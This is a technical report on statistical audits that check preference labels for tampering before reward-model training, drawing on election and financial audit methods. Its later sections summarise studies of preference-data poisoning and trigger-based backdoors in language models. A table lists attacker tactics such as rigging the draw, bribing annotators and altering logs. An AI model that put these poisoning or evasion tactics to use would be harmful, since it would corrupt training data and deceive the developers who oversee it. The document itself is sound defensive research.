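| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The log contains the choices people made | The annotation page recorded the wrong answer |
| The file, log and recipe were final before the draw | Someone restored only the labels in the sample |
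| Nobody could predict or influence the draw | An attacker left the predicted rows alone |
| Every row has one log entry with the same text, and every removed row has a valid reason | Someone inserted, deleted or rewrote comparisons |
| The margin is not too high | The frozen network had already learned from the same labels, or training stopped too early |
| Training is repeatable | Two runs on identical labels rank a test pair differently |
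| The auditor counts every mismatch and missing entry | The auditor accepts a plausible excuse |
| The developer has only one attempt | The developer repeats the audit until it succeeds |

If a developer could discard a disappointing audit and start again with new dice rolls, a file with a wrong outcome would have two chances to pass, and its risk of passing could rise from 5% to 9.75%. The developer should therefore announce each audit in advance and publish the result, including any full check.

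The accuracy of the log is the hardest assumption to test. The 300 choices that staff could note privately would rule out only error rates of 1% or more. In the running example, 1% is 1,000 labels, 20 times the 50-label margin. Panda warns of a similar problem with spot checks of AI agents' results, where a clean sample limits how many errors could remain hidden but doesn't show that there are none.

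An auditor could divide the margin between the two kinds of error. If wrong log entries and altered labels together number at least 50, at least 25 must be of one kind. The auditor would run two tests, each able to rule out 25 or more errors of one kind, and confirm the outcome only if both passed. Each test could use the full 5% risk limit, as when an election audit tests several assertions about one contest. But the auditor would have to compare about 11,300 rows with the log, and staff would have to note about 12,000 choices. Few developers would pay for that, so in practice an audit with a small margin can cover only what happened after logging.

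### Checking influential labels more often

Some labels can affect the reward model more than others. If an auditor samples all labels with equal probability, most of the sample will be less influential labels, but the auditor still has to assume that an attacker altered the most influential ones. The auditor can avoid wasting effort on less influential labels by drawing influential ones more often.

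The linear bound already contains a measure of influence. With v_i and u again standing for the feature differences in comparison i and the test pair, and g for the test pair's score gap, give label i the weight

b_i = ‖u‖‖v_i‖ / (λg).

The weight of label i is the largest share of the score gap that reversing the label could remove, according to the bound for linear models. The test pair is certain to keep its order if the weights of the altered labels add up to less than 1. The auditor therefore tests whether this total, the altered weight, reaches 1.

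Let B be the sum of all the weights, and let the auditor draw each label with probability b_i/B, returning it before the next draw. If the outcome is wrong, the altered weight is at least 1, so each draw has at least a 1/B chance of finding an altered label. The chance that n draws all miss is at most (1 − 1/B)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the risk limit gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − 1/B) ≈ 3B,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − 1/B) is close to −1/B. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives the same formula for election audits. It has the margin divided by the total possible error in place of 1/B.

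In the linear example with a margin of 50, every vector has length 1 and each weight is 0.02, so B is 2,000 and the auditor needs about 6,000 draws. Some rows come up more than once, so the auditor looks up only about 5,800 different log entries. An unweighted audit would require the same number, because every label is equally influential.

Weighting helps when some comparisons have more influence than others. Suppose 5,000 comparisons have vectors of length 2 and the other 95,000 have vectors of length 0.5. An attacker could close the gap with 25 of the longer ones, so an unweighted audit would have a margin of 25 and need about 11,300 rows. The weights add up to 1,150, so a weighted audit would need about 3,440 draws, less than a third as many.

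To draw labels, a program can give each one lottery tickets in proportion to its weight. Panda uses whole numbers of tickets, so the draw can be repeated exactly. An agent's run may matter more against one rival than against another, so Panda gives each run the largest weight it has against any rival. The linear bound avoids this complication because, in the linear model, changing the test pair multiplies every label's weight by the same number and leaves the draw probabilities unchanged.

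One sample can therefore cover a whole list of test pairs. The auditor calculates B for the most fragile pair, the one with the largest ‖u‖/g. If the outcome allows 50 reversals among 1,000 pairs, the auditor can use the 51st most fragile pair instead. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) similarly relax an election outcome by testing whether a party really won enough seats to govern, not whether every reported seat is correct. Their task is harder because each seat has its own ballots, so they have to combine separate tests and decide where to sample next.

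The auditor should first check every label with a weight of 1 or more, because reversing any one of them alone could change the outcome. If these labels all match the log, any tampering that changed the outcome must be among the remaining labels, which the auditor can sample by weight.

Election officials have used similar weights for batches of ballots, based on the largest error each batch could contain. Sometimes they had to assume that limit. For example, Hall and colleagues describe a New Jersey law that let auditors assume that no more than 20% of the votes in a district had gone to the wrong candidate. If the real error was larger, errors in fewer districts could have changed the result, and the sample might have been too small to find them. The limit on a label's influence is safer because it follows from the training recipe, and reversing the label can't change it.

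However, changing the text of an answer can change the comparison's weight. An attacker could replace an influential comparison with one that has nearly identical answers, which would have a small weight and be left out of most samples. A program should therefore check the text of every row before the draw. If the annotation system commits to the text and the label separately, the program can do this without opening the label records.

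Yang and colleagues use almost the same measure to choose which comparisons to discard before training. The audit keeps those comparisons in the file and uses weighted sampling to check more of them.

### How accountants sample by value

Accountants use a similar method called monetary-unit sampling. They give every dollar in a set of accounts the same chance of selection and check the transaction that contains each selected dollar, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one.

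GAO generally recommends this method when auditors know the recorded amounts, expect few errors and mainly want to find overstatements. No item can be overstated by more than its recorded amount, just as no reversed label can have more influence than its weight. The method is poor at finding missing or understated items, so auditors may sample another source, such as a shipping log, to check that the company billed every shipment.

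When accountants find an error, they project it onto the rest of the accounts. In GAO's example, the sample contains one item for every $300,000. A $100 error in a $1,000 item is an error of 10%, so it represents $30,000 of likely error. An altered label is always wrong by its full weight, so in a sample of 6,000 draws with B = 2,000, each mismatch represents an altered weight of about 0.33, or a third of the amount that could change the outcome.

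Financial auditors have more discretion than election auditors. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US regulator of public-company audits, allows both statistical and nonstatistical samples. An auditor who chooses a nonstatistical sample relies on professional judgement and can't state the maximum chance of missing a serious error. A risk-limiting audit must state that maximum, so it can't rely on a nonstatistical sample.

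Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, combine sampling by value with the betting approach used in election audits. They want to estimate the share of a company's reported money that is wrong. Let π_i be transaction i's share of the total value, f_i the fraction of it that is wrong, and q_i the chance of drawing it next. After each draw, the auditor records

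Z = f_i · π_i / q_i.

Dividing by q_i corrects for some transactions being more likely to be drawn. The expected value of Z is the sum of q_i · f_i · π_i/q_i, which simplifies to the sum of f_i · π_i. This is the misstated share remaining among the unchecked transactions, whatever probabilities the auditor chose. The auditor can therefore change the probabilities during the audit and still make fair bets. For labels, π_i would be b_i/B, and f_i would be 1 for an altered label and 0 otherwise.

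In simulations of financial audits, the large transactions were on average between ten and a thousand times the size of the small ones. With uniform sampling and the betting method alone, the auditor had to check every transaction before narrowing the misstated share to a range five percentage points wide. Sampling by value required far fewer checks, especially when only a few transactions were large. The gain is probably smaller for preference labels. A few comparisons may have very little influence because their answers are nearly identical, but most are unlikely to differ in influence by a factor of a thousand.

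The method needs one change before it can audit labels. Shekhar and colleagues mainly estimate the size of the error, but in an appendix they sketch a test of whether it is below a tolerance. That test stops early only if the accounts look wrong. A label audit must instead stop early only when the evidence shows that the altered weight is below 1. *RiLACS* already uses this rule for elections. It keeps a range of plausible values for the average ballot score and confirms the result once the whole range is on the winner's side.

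Shekhar and colleagues also let an AI system predict which transactions are wrong. If its predictions are known to be accurate, the auditor can check suspicious transactions more often. If their quality is unknown, the auditor can use them to adjust the estimate, and the method gradually stops relying on them if they don't help. A label auditor could use an AI judge in the same way, treating a label as suspicious when the judge disagrees with it. The judge would probably help least with near-ties, where it has little basis for disagreeing with an altered label.

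### What one clerical mismatch costs

Suppose a developer has proved a margin of 1,000 labels, so that the outcome could be wrong only if at least 1% of the labels are altered. The auditor needs 298 matching rows. At row 200, the log contains A and the training file contains B. The annotator had corrected a mistaken click, but a software fault saved only the first choice in the log, so the auditor has a mismatch even though the training label is right.

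Even rare faults of this kind can disrupt an audit. If they affected 100 of the 100,000 labels, which is well below the margin, a sample of 298 would have a 26% chance of including at least one.

The auditor can prepare by choosing a larger fixed sample that allows one mismatch. If 1% of the labels are altered, the chance of finding no more than one in n draws is

0.99ⁿ + n · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

This falls below 5% at n = 473. If the file had 100 clerical faults, the larger sample would have only about an 8% chance of containing two or more and failing.

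The auditor has to choose the sample size of 473 rows before seeing any results. Suppose the auditor instead plans for 298 rows, finds one mismatch, and then decides to accept the file if another 175 rows match. A file with 1% of its labels altered would then have two ways to pass, and the risk of accepting it would be about 7.6%. GAO warns against the same mistake in financial audits. At a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence, its tables require 45 items if the auditor allows no errors and 78 if one is allowed. An auditor who has found too many errors may not enlarge the sample and use the tables again.

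A running test avoids this problem because the auditor can continue after a mismatch without changing the rules. With Stark's ALPHA test, the auditor could use the same 90% penalty for a mismatch as in the election example. Panda avoids choosing a single penalty by running four versions of a test side by side and averaging them. The worst possible result reduces the evidence by 25%, 50%, 75% or 85%, depending on the version. The average is still valid because none of the four rises in expectation when the outcome is wrong.

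The table applies these methods to the 1% tolerance, with a 5% risk limit and rows that may come up more than once.

| Mismatches found | Fixed sample planned for that number | Running test with a 90% penalty | Average of four running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 436 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 636 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 831 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 | 1,020 |

A fixed sample needs the fewest rows if the auditor correctly predicts the number of mismatches. The running tests need more rows but no prediction. Averaging needs more rows when the file is clean and slightly fewer from the second mismatch onwards, so it suits a developer who expects some mismatches.

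With weighted sampling, a fixed sample likewise needs about 3B draws if it allows no mismatches and 4.7B if it allows one. For the 50-label margin, one clerical error would increase the sample from about 6,000 draws to 9,500.

The auditor should not excuse the mismatch, even if the explanation is convincing. GAO lets financial auditors leave an error out of their projection if they have highly persuasive evidence that it is unrepresentative and the audit director approves. A label audit needs a stricter rule because someone who altered a label could also invent a software fault to explain the mismatch, and excusing a real mismatch could break the risk limit. Counting a harmless one can only make the audit longer.

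### When ten labels could change the outcome

With a margin of 10, the auditor must rule out ten altered labels among 100,000. If the sample contains a share s of the rows, the chance that it misses all ten is about (1 − s)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives s = 0.259, so the auditor must check about 25,900 rows. Weighted sampling doesn't help if all the labels are equally influential. Each weight is then 0.1 and B is 10,000, so the auditor needs about 30,000 draws, which cover roughly 25,900 different rows.

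Clerical errors are a much greater problem at this margin. If the file contained only one, the sample would have a 26% chance of including it. A fixed sample would need about 39,400 rows to allow one mismatch and about 50,700 to allow two. If the file contained ten harmless errors, the auditor would have to expect to check every row.

Sampling still saves a good deal of work compared with accepting no risk. Shekhar and colleagues point out that an auditor who accepts no risk should check the largest items first and stop when the rest are too small to matter. If ten equally influential labels were enough to change the outcome, that auditor would have to check 99,991 of the 100,000. Accepting a 5% risk removes about three-quarters of those checks if the file is clean. A developer who expects even a few logging faults should plan for a full check or choose test pairs with wider score gaps before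 the audit begins.

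## What changes when labels are audited topic by topic?

Suppose someone alters 100 labels, all in a chemistry topic. That is 5% of the topic's 2,000 labels but only 0.1% of the 100,000 in the running example. A uniform sample of 298 rows has about a 26% chance of including any of them. If the auditor instead makes 59 draws from the chemistry topic alone, the chance is 95%.

The margin determines whether the 298-row sample is inadequate. That sample size is based on the assumption that changing the outcome would take at least 1,000 altered labels. If the developer proved this for a test list that includes chemistry pairs, 100 altered labels can't change the result for those pairs. If the list contains only general questions, the proof doesn't cover chemistry, and the auditor needs to look at that topic separately.

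Auditors may divide a dataset into strata for two reasons. They may want one conclusion about the whole dataset but have to sample each part separately, for example because each vendor keeps its own log. Or they may want a conclusion about each topic, which usually takes many more checks.

### One conclusion from separate samples

Election officials often have to sample groups of ballots separately. California law requires each county to draw its own audit sample, even for a statewide race. In Colorado in 2018, counties with about 98% of the state's voters had machines that kept a record of each ballot, so officials could run comparison audits there. The other counties' machines kept no such records, so officials could run only polling audits in those counties. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) presents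 a method for combining the two kinds of audit.

Officials know how much error would change the winner, but not how that error would be divided among the strata. SUITE therefore considers every possible division. Suppose two vendors each supplied 50,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, and the margin is 1,000 labels. If the outcome is wrong, one vendor's half might contain all 1,000 altered labels, each half might contain 500, or the division might be anything in between. For each division, the auditor would:

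1. Calculate a P-value for each vendor, which is the chance of a sample at least as clean as the real one if that vendor's half contained its assumed number of altered labels.
2. Combine the two P-values with Fisher's formula, −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂).
3. Convert the result into a single P-value, using the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom (two for each vendor).

The auditor can stop only if the largest of these combined P-values is no more than 5%. If the outcome is wrong, at least one division is true of the real file, and the auditor has at most a 5% chance of rejecting that division. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test because "the outcome is wrong" is a union of many possible divisions, and each division is an intersection of claims about single strata.

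Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, describe simpler methods that take more work. One is to divide the margin between vendors in advance, say at 500 labels each, much as it is divided between log errors and altered labels. The auditor tests each vendor at a 5% risk limit and checks every label if either test fails. Another method, for a stratum with no usable records, is to assume that all its labels are wrong and subtract their number from the margin. If 500 of the 100,000 comparisons had no log entry, the auditor would have to rule out 500 altered labels among the other 99,500, which takes 595 matching draws instead of 299.

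### Multiplying the evidence

Newer methods replace the P-values with T, the running measure of evidence from Stark's ALPHA. The auditor keeps a separate T for each stratum and multiplies them. The samples are independent, so if every T comes from bets that are at best fair, the product does too, and its threshold is still 20. Fisher's formula, applied to the same evidence, would require a product of about 115 for two strata, and a higher one with each stratum added.

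*Sweeter than SUITE* (Spertus and Stark, 2022) reanalysed a 2018 pilot audit in Kalamazoo, Michigan, where officials had drawn 8 ballots from one stratum and 32 from another. The risk was 3.7% under SUITE. Using newer tests within each stratum, still combined by Fisher's formula, reduced it to 2.2%, and multiplying the evidence from the two strata instead reduced it to 0.3%. ONEAudit, Stark's later method, which doesn't need strata, gives 2% for the same pilot.

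In the running example, the auditor could take six rows from each of the 50 topics, 300 in all. The 1,000 altered labels are hardest to rule out when they are spread evenly, with 20 in every topic. Each match then multiplies T by 1/0.99, and 300 matches bring it to 20.4. If all 1,000 were in one topic, they would make up half of its labels, and six matches there would multiply T by 64.

The table shows each method applied to a margin of 1,000 labels at a 5% risk limit, assuming that every row matches and that the auditor returns each row before drawing the next.

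| Method | Draws with two vendors | Draws with 50 topics |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform sample | 299 | 299 |
| Multiply the evidence | 300 | 300 |
| Combine P-values with Fisher's formula | 474 | 6,200 |
| Give each part a fixed share of the margin | 598 | 14,950 |
| Set an upper limit for each part, then add the limits | 732 | 34,250 |

Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) explain in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* that adding separate limits is wasteful because it protects the estimate for every stratum at once, although only the total matters, and requires the evidence in each stratum to pass a high threshold alone. When the auditor multiplies the evidence across strata, a modest amount from each is enough.

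The auditor can also use the results so far to decide where to draw next. Spertus and Stark give the example of an election with two equal strata. The auditor is testing one division, in which the winner's average score is at most 0.25 in the first stratum and 0.75 in the second. After 50 ballots from each, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6. More ballots from the first stratum will probably strengthen the evidence against this division, while more from the second probably won't. Choosing the more useful stratum doesn't increase the risk, as long as the choice depends only on ballots already drawn.

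However, multiplying the evidence works well only if the auditor adjusts the bets to each division. In simulations of comparison audits with two strata of 200 ballots, Spertus and colleagues found that using the same bets for every division required all 400 ballots. Splitting the possible divisions into 100 ranges, each with its own bets, reduced the average to 57 ballots. Using 500 ranges reduced it to 55, but the calculation took 99 seconds instead of 20. This kind of search would be impractical with 50 topics. For larger numbers of strata, Spertus and colleagues suggest always betting a fixed fraction of the maximum allowed, which lets a computer find the hardest division efficiently.

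They also found that stratifying reduces the sample most when the margin is small and the strata differ greatly. In a comparison audit with an accurate log, nearly every row in every topic matches, so the strata differ little. The reasons for stratifying would then be practical, such as letting vendors supply records at different times.

### Certifying every topic

A mayoral race may appear on only a small fraction of a county's ballots. Lindeman and colleagues point out that auditing such a race is much more efficient if officials draw only from the ballots that contain it. In a sample of the whole county, most ballots would provide no information about the race.

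A topic can be audited in the same way if it has its own tolerance. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 100 of the 2,000 labels in each topic (5%) have been altered. With no mismatches, this takes 59 draws per topic, or 2,950 for all 50 topics. Because the audit makes the single claim that every topic passes, each test can use the full 5% risk limit, as when an election audit has to confirm several assertions.

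A developer who wants to publish a separate certificate for each topic that passes needs more evidence than one who claims only that all 50 pass. Suppose 20 topics are over the limit, and each has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The claim that all 50 pass would be confirmed only if all 20 wrongly passed, which is extremely unlikely. But with separate certificates, the developer would publish a false one if even one of the 20 passed, and the chance of that could be as high as 64%. To keep the chance of any false certificate at 5%, the auditor can limit each topic's chance of wrongly passing to 0.1%. This takes 135 draws per topic, or 6,750 in total.

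Auditing topic by topic lets the developer use the certificates for the topics that passed even if others fail. A developer who needs all 50 topics to pass has nothing to publish until the auditor has dealt with every failure. But the auditor can limit a full check to the topic that failed, reading 2,000 rows instead of 100,000. That topic passes once the developer has restored its altered labels.

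For the single claim, stratifying barely reduces the number of draws. A uniform sample of 2,995 rows would also have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered labels, wherever they were. The audit is large because the tolerance has fallen from 1,000 labels to 100. Stratifying helps much more when topics need different tolerances. If the limit were 20 altered labels in chemistry and 100 in every other topic, separate samples would take 3,190 draws, whereas a uniform sample would need about 15,000 to have the same chance of finding at least one of 20 altered labels.

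The developer also must not treat a result for part of the data as a result for all of it. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot audit that covered only the mail ballots in San Francisco's 2019 election for district attorney. A sample of 200 confirmed, with a measured risk of 0.3%, that Suzy Loftus had won among the mail ballots, but Chesa Boudin won the election as a whole.

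### The penalty for separate answers

In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) gives a general estimate of how much more data separate answers require. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an average over J equally important strata. The researcher can calculate one interval from all the observations, or calculate an interval for each stratum and average them. With separate intervals, each stratum gets only 1/J of the observations. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each interval is about √J times as wide as the pooled one. Averaging them doesn't narrow the result, because the averaged interval allows for every stratum being wrong in the same direction. The researcher therefore needs about J times as many observations to match the pooled interval's width, and even more because all J intervals have to be right at once.

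The 50-topic column above shows a similar penalty. Adding separate limits takes 115 times as many draws as a uniform sample. A factor of 50 comes from the number of topics, and a further factor of 2.3 comes from the stricter error rate for each topic.

Hait compared pooled and subject-by-subject auditing on existing results from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Both audits aimed to confirm that the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct was better overall than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Pooling the questions took a median of 305 comparisons. Keeping a valid interval for every subject took between 23,985 and 30,385, depending on how the subjects were weighted, even with the best sampling plan for each weighting. Hait notes that the method of Spertus and colleagues could be much more efficient than separate intervals when only the overall result matters, so the extra comparisons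 come from guaranteeing a valid interval for each of the 57 subjects, not from stratification itself.

Between these extremes, Hait also tested whether Llama was better under three weightings of the subjects at once, and under any mixture of the three. This took a median of 285 comparisons, against 185–205 for a single weighting with the same kind of test. Because all three tests had to pass, each could again use the full 5% error rate. The sampling plan used information about the full results that a real evaluator wouldn't have, so the number of extra comparisons would probably be somewhat higher in practice. A developer who doesn't yet know which topics users will ask about most could audit several plausible mixtures without certifying every topic.

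### When most topics are enough

A developer could also claim that at least 45 of the 50 topics pass. The mathematics comes from Freestone and colleagues' audit of parliamentary majorities. In India's 2014 election, the Bharatiya Janata Party reportedly won 282 seats and needed 272 for a majority. If it really won fewer than 272, at least 11 of the reported wins were false. The auditor keeps a T for every seat and multiplies the 11 smallest. This product can't be larger than the product for 11 false wins, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

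In simulated polling audits of that election, confirming every seat took about 250 million ballots, while confirming the majority typically took a few hundred thousand. Some seats were nearly tied, and an audit of every seat can't finish until it has confirmed the closest one. When an audit only has to confirm the majority, strong evidence from other seats can make up for weak evidence in a close one.

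To confirm that at least 45 of 50 topics meet the tolerance, the auditor would multiply the six smallest values of T. With a tolerance of 5% per topic and no mismatches, ten draws from each topic would be enough, or 500 in total instead of 2,950.

This saving is hard to justify for safety. A government keeps its majority whichever ten surplus seats it loses, but a developer may care far more about chemistry than about travel. The weaker claim would still be true if an attacker had picked five topics and altered every label in them. A developer could certify the sensitive topics individually and use the weaker claim for the rest.

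Freestone and colleagues also found that the auditor can waste much effort on failing strata. Their simplest adaptive plan always sampled the seats with the weakest evidence. When they made five of the reported wins false, the plan needed 3.8 million ballots instead of about 400,000, because evidence for a false win never accumulates. Plans that stopped sampling apparently false seats did much better. A label auditor could likewise stop sampling a topic that produces many mismatches, if the claim allows some topics to fail.

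### When comparisons are in the wrong topic

To sample one topic, the auditor needs a reliable list of the comparisons in it. Election officials need the same kind of list for a contest that appears on only some ballots, but the machine records could be wrong about which ballots contain it. Blom and colleagues explain that the software in the San Francisco pilot can still keep the risk limit if officials know the largest number of ballots that could contain the contest. If the list falls short of that number, officials fill the gap with placeholders, as they do for missing ballots.

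Suppose the vendor's assignment records show 2,000 chemistry comparisons, but the training file lists only 1,950. The missing 50 could all be altered, so the auditor has to rule out another 50 among those listed. That takes 116 matching draws instead of 59. If 100 were missing, they would use up the whole tolerance, and the auditor could not certify the topic from any sample.

A correct total isn't enough, because someone could swap the topic tags on 100 altered chemistry comparisons with those on 100 travel comparisons. If the log records topics, a program can catch this by comparing every tag with the log before the draw.

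If the developer assigns topics later with an AI classifier, the log won't contain the tags. The developer can publish the classifier in advance and let the auditor rerun it on the logged text. This prevents anyone from changing the tags unnoticed, but it doesn't make them accurate. A classifier that recognises 95% of chemistry comparisons would assign 100 of the 2,000 to other topics, and an attacker who could run it would know which ones. The auditor could certify labels only for chemistry as the classifier defines it, which may differ from what users would call chemistry.

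### Labels in one topic can move scores in another

A more serious weakness in the comparison with a mayoral race is that a reward model uses the same weights for every topic. Labels about travel can therefore change how it ranks answers about chemistry, whereas votes in other contests can't change who becomes mayor.

Even the Bradley–Terry formula alone links different preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three answers, A, B and C. Score gaps add up, so the chance that people prefer A to B follows from how each compares with C. Suppose the data show that 99% of people prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. One model learns 99.99% for the comparison of A with C, and another learns 98.01%. The formula then gives a 99.5% chance that people prefer A to B in one model and 50% in the other. (Xu and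 Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, which appears to be a slip.)

The effect is so large because, when a preference is nearly unanimous, a small change in its probability requires a large change in the score gap. The gap between A and C is 9.2 in one model and 3.9 in the other. Topics where annotators nearly always agree, such as refusing plainly dangerous requests, may therefore be sensitive in this way. But the example involves three answers that people compare directly, whereas comparisons in different topics rarely share an answer and affect each other mainly through the features the model uses to score answers.

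In a linear reward model, some features might measure length or politeness, which matter in every topic. If someone altered travel labels to favour longer answers, the weight on length would rise and longer chemistry answers would score higher too. The margin of 50 in the linear example allows for this because it holds whichever topics the altered labels are in.

A topic certificate therefore shows that few labels in the topic have been altered, but not that the model's rankings in that topic are right. All 50 topics could meet the 5% limit and together contain as many as 4,950 altered labels, which is 99 times that margin. To confirm the ranking of a chemistry pair, the auditor has to sample from the whole dataset, as in an audit of a statewide race.

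The exception is a model whose topics share no features. The loss then splits into a separate sum for each topic, so travel labels can't affect chemistry scores. A developer could arrange this by freezing the network and training a different last layer for each topic. If the chemistry pair still had the linear example's score gap of 0.5, its margin of 50 would be 2.5% of the 2,000 chemistry labels. Confirming it would then take 119 matching draws, compared with about 6,000 from the whole dataset.

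But the gap would probably shrink, because each layer would have only 2,000 comparisons to outweigh the same penalty. At a gap of 0.1, the margin would be 10 and the auditor would need 598 draws. The model would also lose anything it could have learned about chemistry answers from the other 49 topics. That might be acceptable for one or two sensitive topics. For all 50, the auditor would need 5,950 draws even with the wider gap, almost as many as for the shared model.

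## Would the audit catch an attack aimed at one behaviour?

Changing a small part of a preference dataset can give a model one harmful habit while barely affecting its ordinary performance. If the attacker reversed labels after people had chosen, about a thousand checks or fewer against a protected log would give the audit a 95% chance of catching any of the attacks described below. The audit wouldn't catch an attack in which annotators honestly preferred the answers that carried the harmful habit.

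### Reversing a few labels

In the main experiment of *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, researchers trained a safety reward model from LLaMA-7B on a public dataset of 30,000 comparisons, in which people had marked the less harmful answer. They tried to raise the score of the answer that a model trained on the original labels scored lowest. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made that answer score at least as high as another answer from the data every time. Lowering the score of the top-scoring answer was equally easy. The model's accuracy on other pairs barely fell.

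The researchers then used poisoned reward models to train a language model. Without an attack, the language model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time. Reversing 1% of labels raised that rate to 93%, and reversing 5% raised it to 99%.

The 0.3% result comes from a single training run on a dataset that was unusually easy to attack. The same prompts and answers recurred in many comparisons, so a few reversed labels could push the target in one direction. Attacks on other tasks required more reversed labels. In product recommendation, attacks reached 100% success with 5% of labels reversed when the model was a neural network, and with 10% when it was linear. In video games, the best attack succeeded nearly half the time with 5% reversed. The result for the linear model is mildly encouraging for an audit, since a provable margin usually requires a linear model.

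If 0.3% of labels were altered, about 997 random checks against the log would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% were altered, about 298 would be enough. But an attacker who only needs to alter labels on answers similar to the target may not need to alter more of them in a larger dataset. If reversing 90 labels still worked among 100,000 comparisons, the auditor would need about 3,300 checks for the same chance of finding one. The attack might also work with fewer than 90, because Kusaka and colleagues showed that choosing different labels can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer reversals.

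### Habits that appear only after a trigger

Some attackers want the harmful behaviour to stay hidden until a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned preference data so that adding a secret word to any prompt would make a model give harmful answers. They found this much harder than planting earlier kinds of hidden behaviour. However, *SAFER* (2025) cites a more worrying later study, in which adding 0.5% poisoned preference data was enough to plant a harmful trigger in a model trained with DPO. An audit would need about 598 checks to rule out that share of altered labels.

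*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models. One set of attacks changed 3% of HH-RLHF so that models would mention a company or a political subject whenever the prompt ended with a harmless-looking question. On average, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. The target mattered as much as the model. In Llama-2-7b, mentions of Tesla rose by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96. Larger models were not consistently safer, and the effect spread to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

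Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the target about as often as clean models did, differing by less than two points. A developer who tested one on ordinary prompts would therefore probably notice nothing.

These attacks edited the prompt and the preferred answer but not the label. A program can find them by comparing the text of every row with the log, so random checks aren't needed. In a second set of attacks, on 5% of UltraFeedback, Fu and colleagues added the trigger and also reversed the preference. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality, where a reversal is less obvious. A second annotator would be unlikely to spot those reversals, but checking against the log would find them as easily as any others.

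*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a more recent attack that was only partly successful. Researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO to make two models criticise AI without being asked. Both models did so more often after training, but this behaviour carried over only partially to new prompts. Training still improved both models' benchmark scores, so a developer would have had reason to keep the data.

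| Experiment | Change to the data | Share | Effect on the target | Ordinary performance | Log checks to rule out that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, reward model | Reversed labels | 0.3% | 100% success | Accuracy barely fell | 997 |
| The same attack, trained language model | Reversed labels | 1% | Chosen 93% of the time, up from under 1% | Reward model's accuracy barely fell | 298 |
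| Fu and colleagues | Edited answers, added a trigger | 3% | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 points | Usually within 2 points | 99 |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Poisoned pairs with a trigger | 10% | More frequent in both models, with partial carry-over to new prompts | Benchmark scores still improved | 29 |

The last column gives the number of checks needed for a 5% risk limit if every label matches. That is the work needed to exclude an attack of the same size, not to certify the model, because these experiments can't rule out that a smaller attack would also work.

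### Why the share of poisoned data is a poor guide

In the table, an attack on 0.3% of the data succeeded completely and one on 10% succeeded only in part. Those experiments differ in many ways, but *Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives a more controlled test. Its researchers planted triggers in LLaMA-3-8B during ordinary fine-tuning, which uses example answers instead of comparisons between answers. They kept the model, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples the same, and success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned.

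If preference data behave similarly, this is another reason not to estimate the margin from random tests.

Triggers also make it harder to choose the outcome. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put prompts containing it on the test list, so every listed pair could keep its order while the hidden behaviour worked as the attacker intended.

The margin for a linear reward model partly solves this, because it limits how far the weights can move, so it also covers prompts that aren't on the list. Suppose an audit of the linear example, where no feature difference is longer than 1, has confirmed that fewer than 50 labels were altered. Any answer that leads another by at least 0.5 would then also have led it under the original labels. This holds for every prompt, including one where a harmful answer leads after a secret word. If the auditor has confirmed that fewer than 40 labels were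 altered, the voting method gives a similar guarantee for any pair on which at least 90 of 100 models agree.

### An attacker who knows the audit

Election auditors publish their methods, so a label auditor should assume that attackers know the sample size, the margin and the weights. The table shows which part of the audit would deal with each kind of attack.

| What the attacker does | What protects the audit | What could still go wrong |
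|---|---|---|
| Tries to guess the sample | The dice roll comes after the file is final | Someone rigs the roll |
| Alters a few very influential labels | Auditors check influential labels more often | The developer has no proven margin |
| Adds or rewrites rows after logging | A program matches every row to the log | Someone has also altered the log |
| Changes choices before logging | Staff privately note their own choices | The changes are rare, or the software recognises staff |
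| Plants or bribes annotators | Trusted people recheck each annotator's work | Each annotator lies only occasionally |
| Moves altered rows to another topic | A program compares topic tags with the log | An AI classifier assigned the topics and made mistakes |
| Corrupts an auditor | A second auditor repeats the checks | Both auditors are corrupt |
| Supplies misleading pairs that people judge honestly | Nothing in the audit | The reward model learns the wrong lesson |

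Knowing the sample size doesn't help an attacker who has to alter the labels before the sample is drawn. If all labels are equally influential, a sample of 298 from 100,000 labels has the same 5% chance of missing any set of 1,000 altered ones. Altering only 300 would raise that chance to 41%, but 300 altered labels can't change the outcome if the developer has correctly proved a margin of 1,000.

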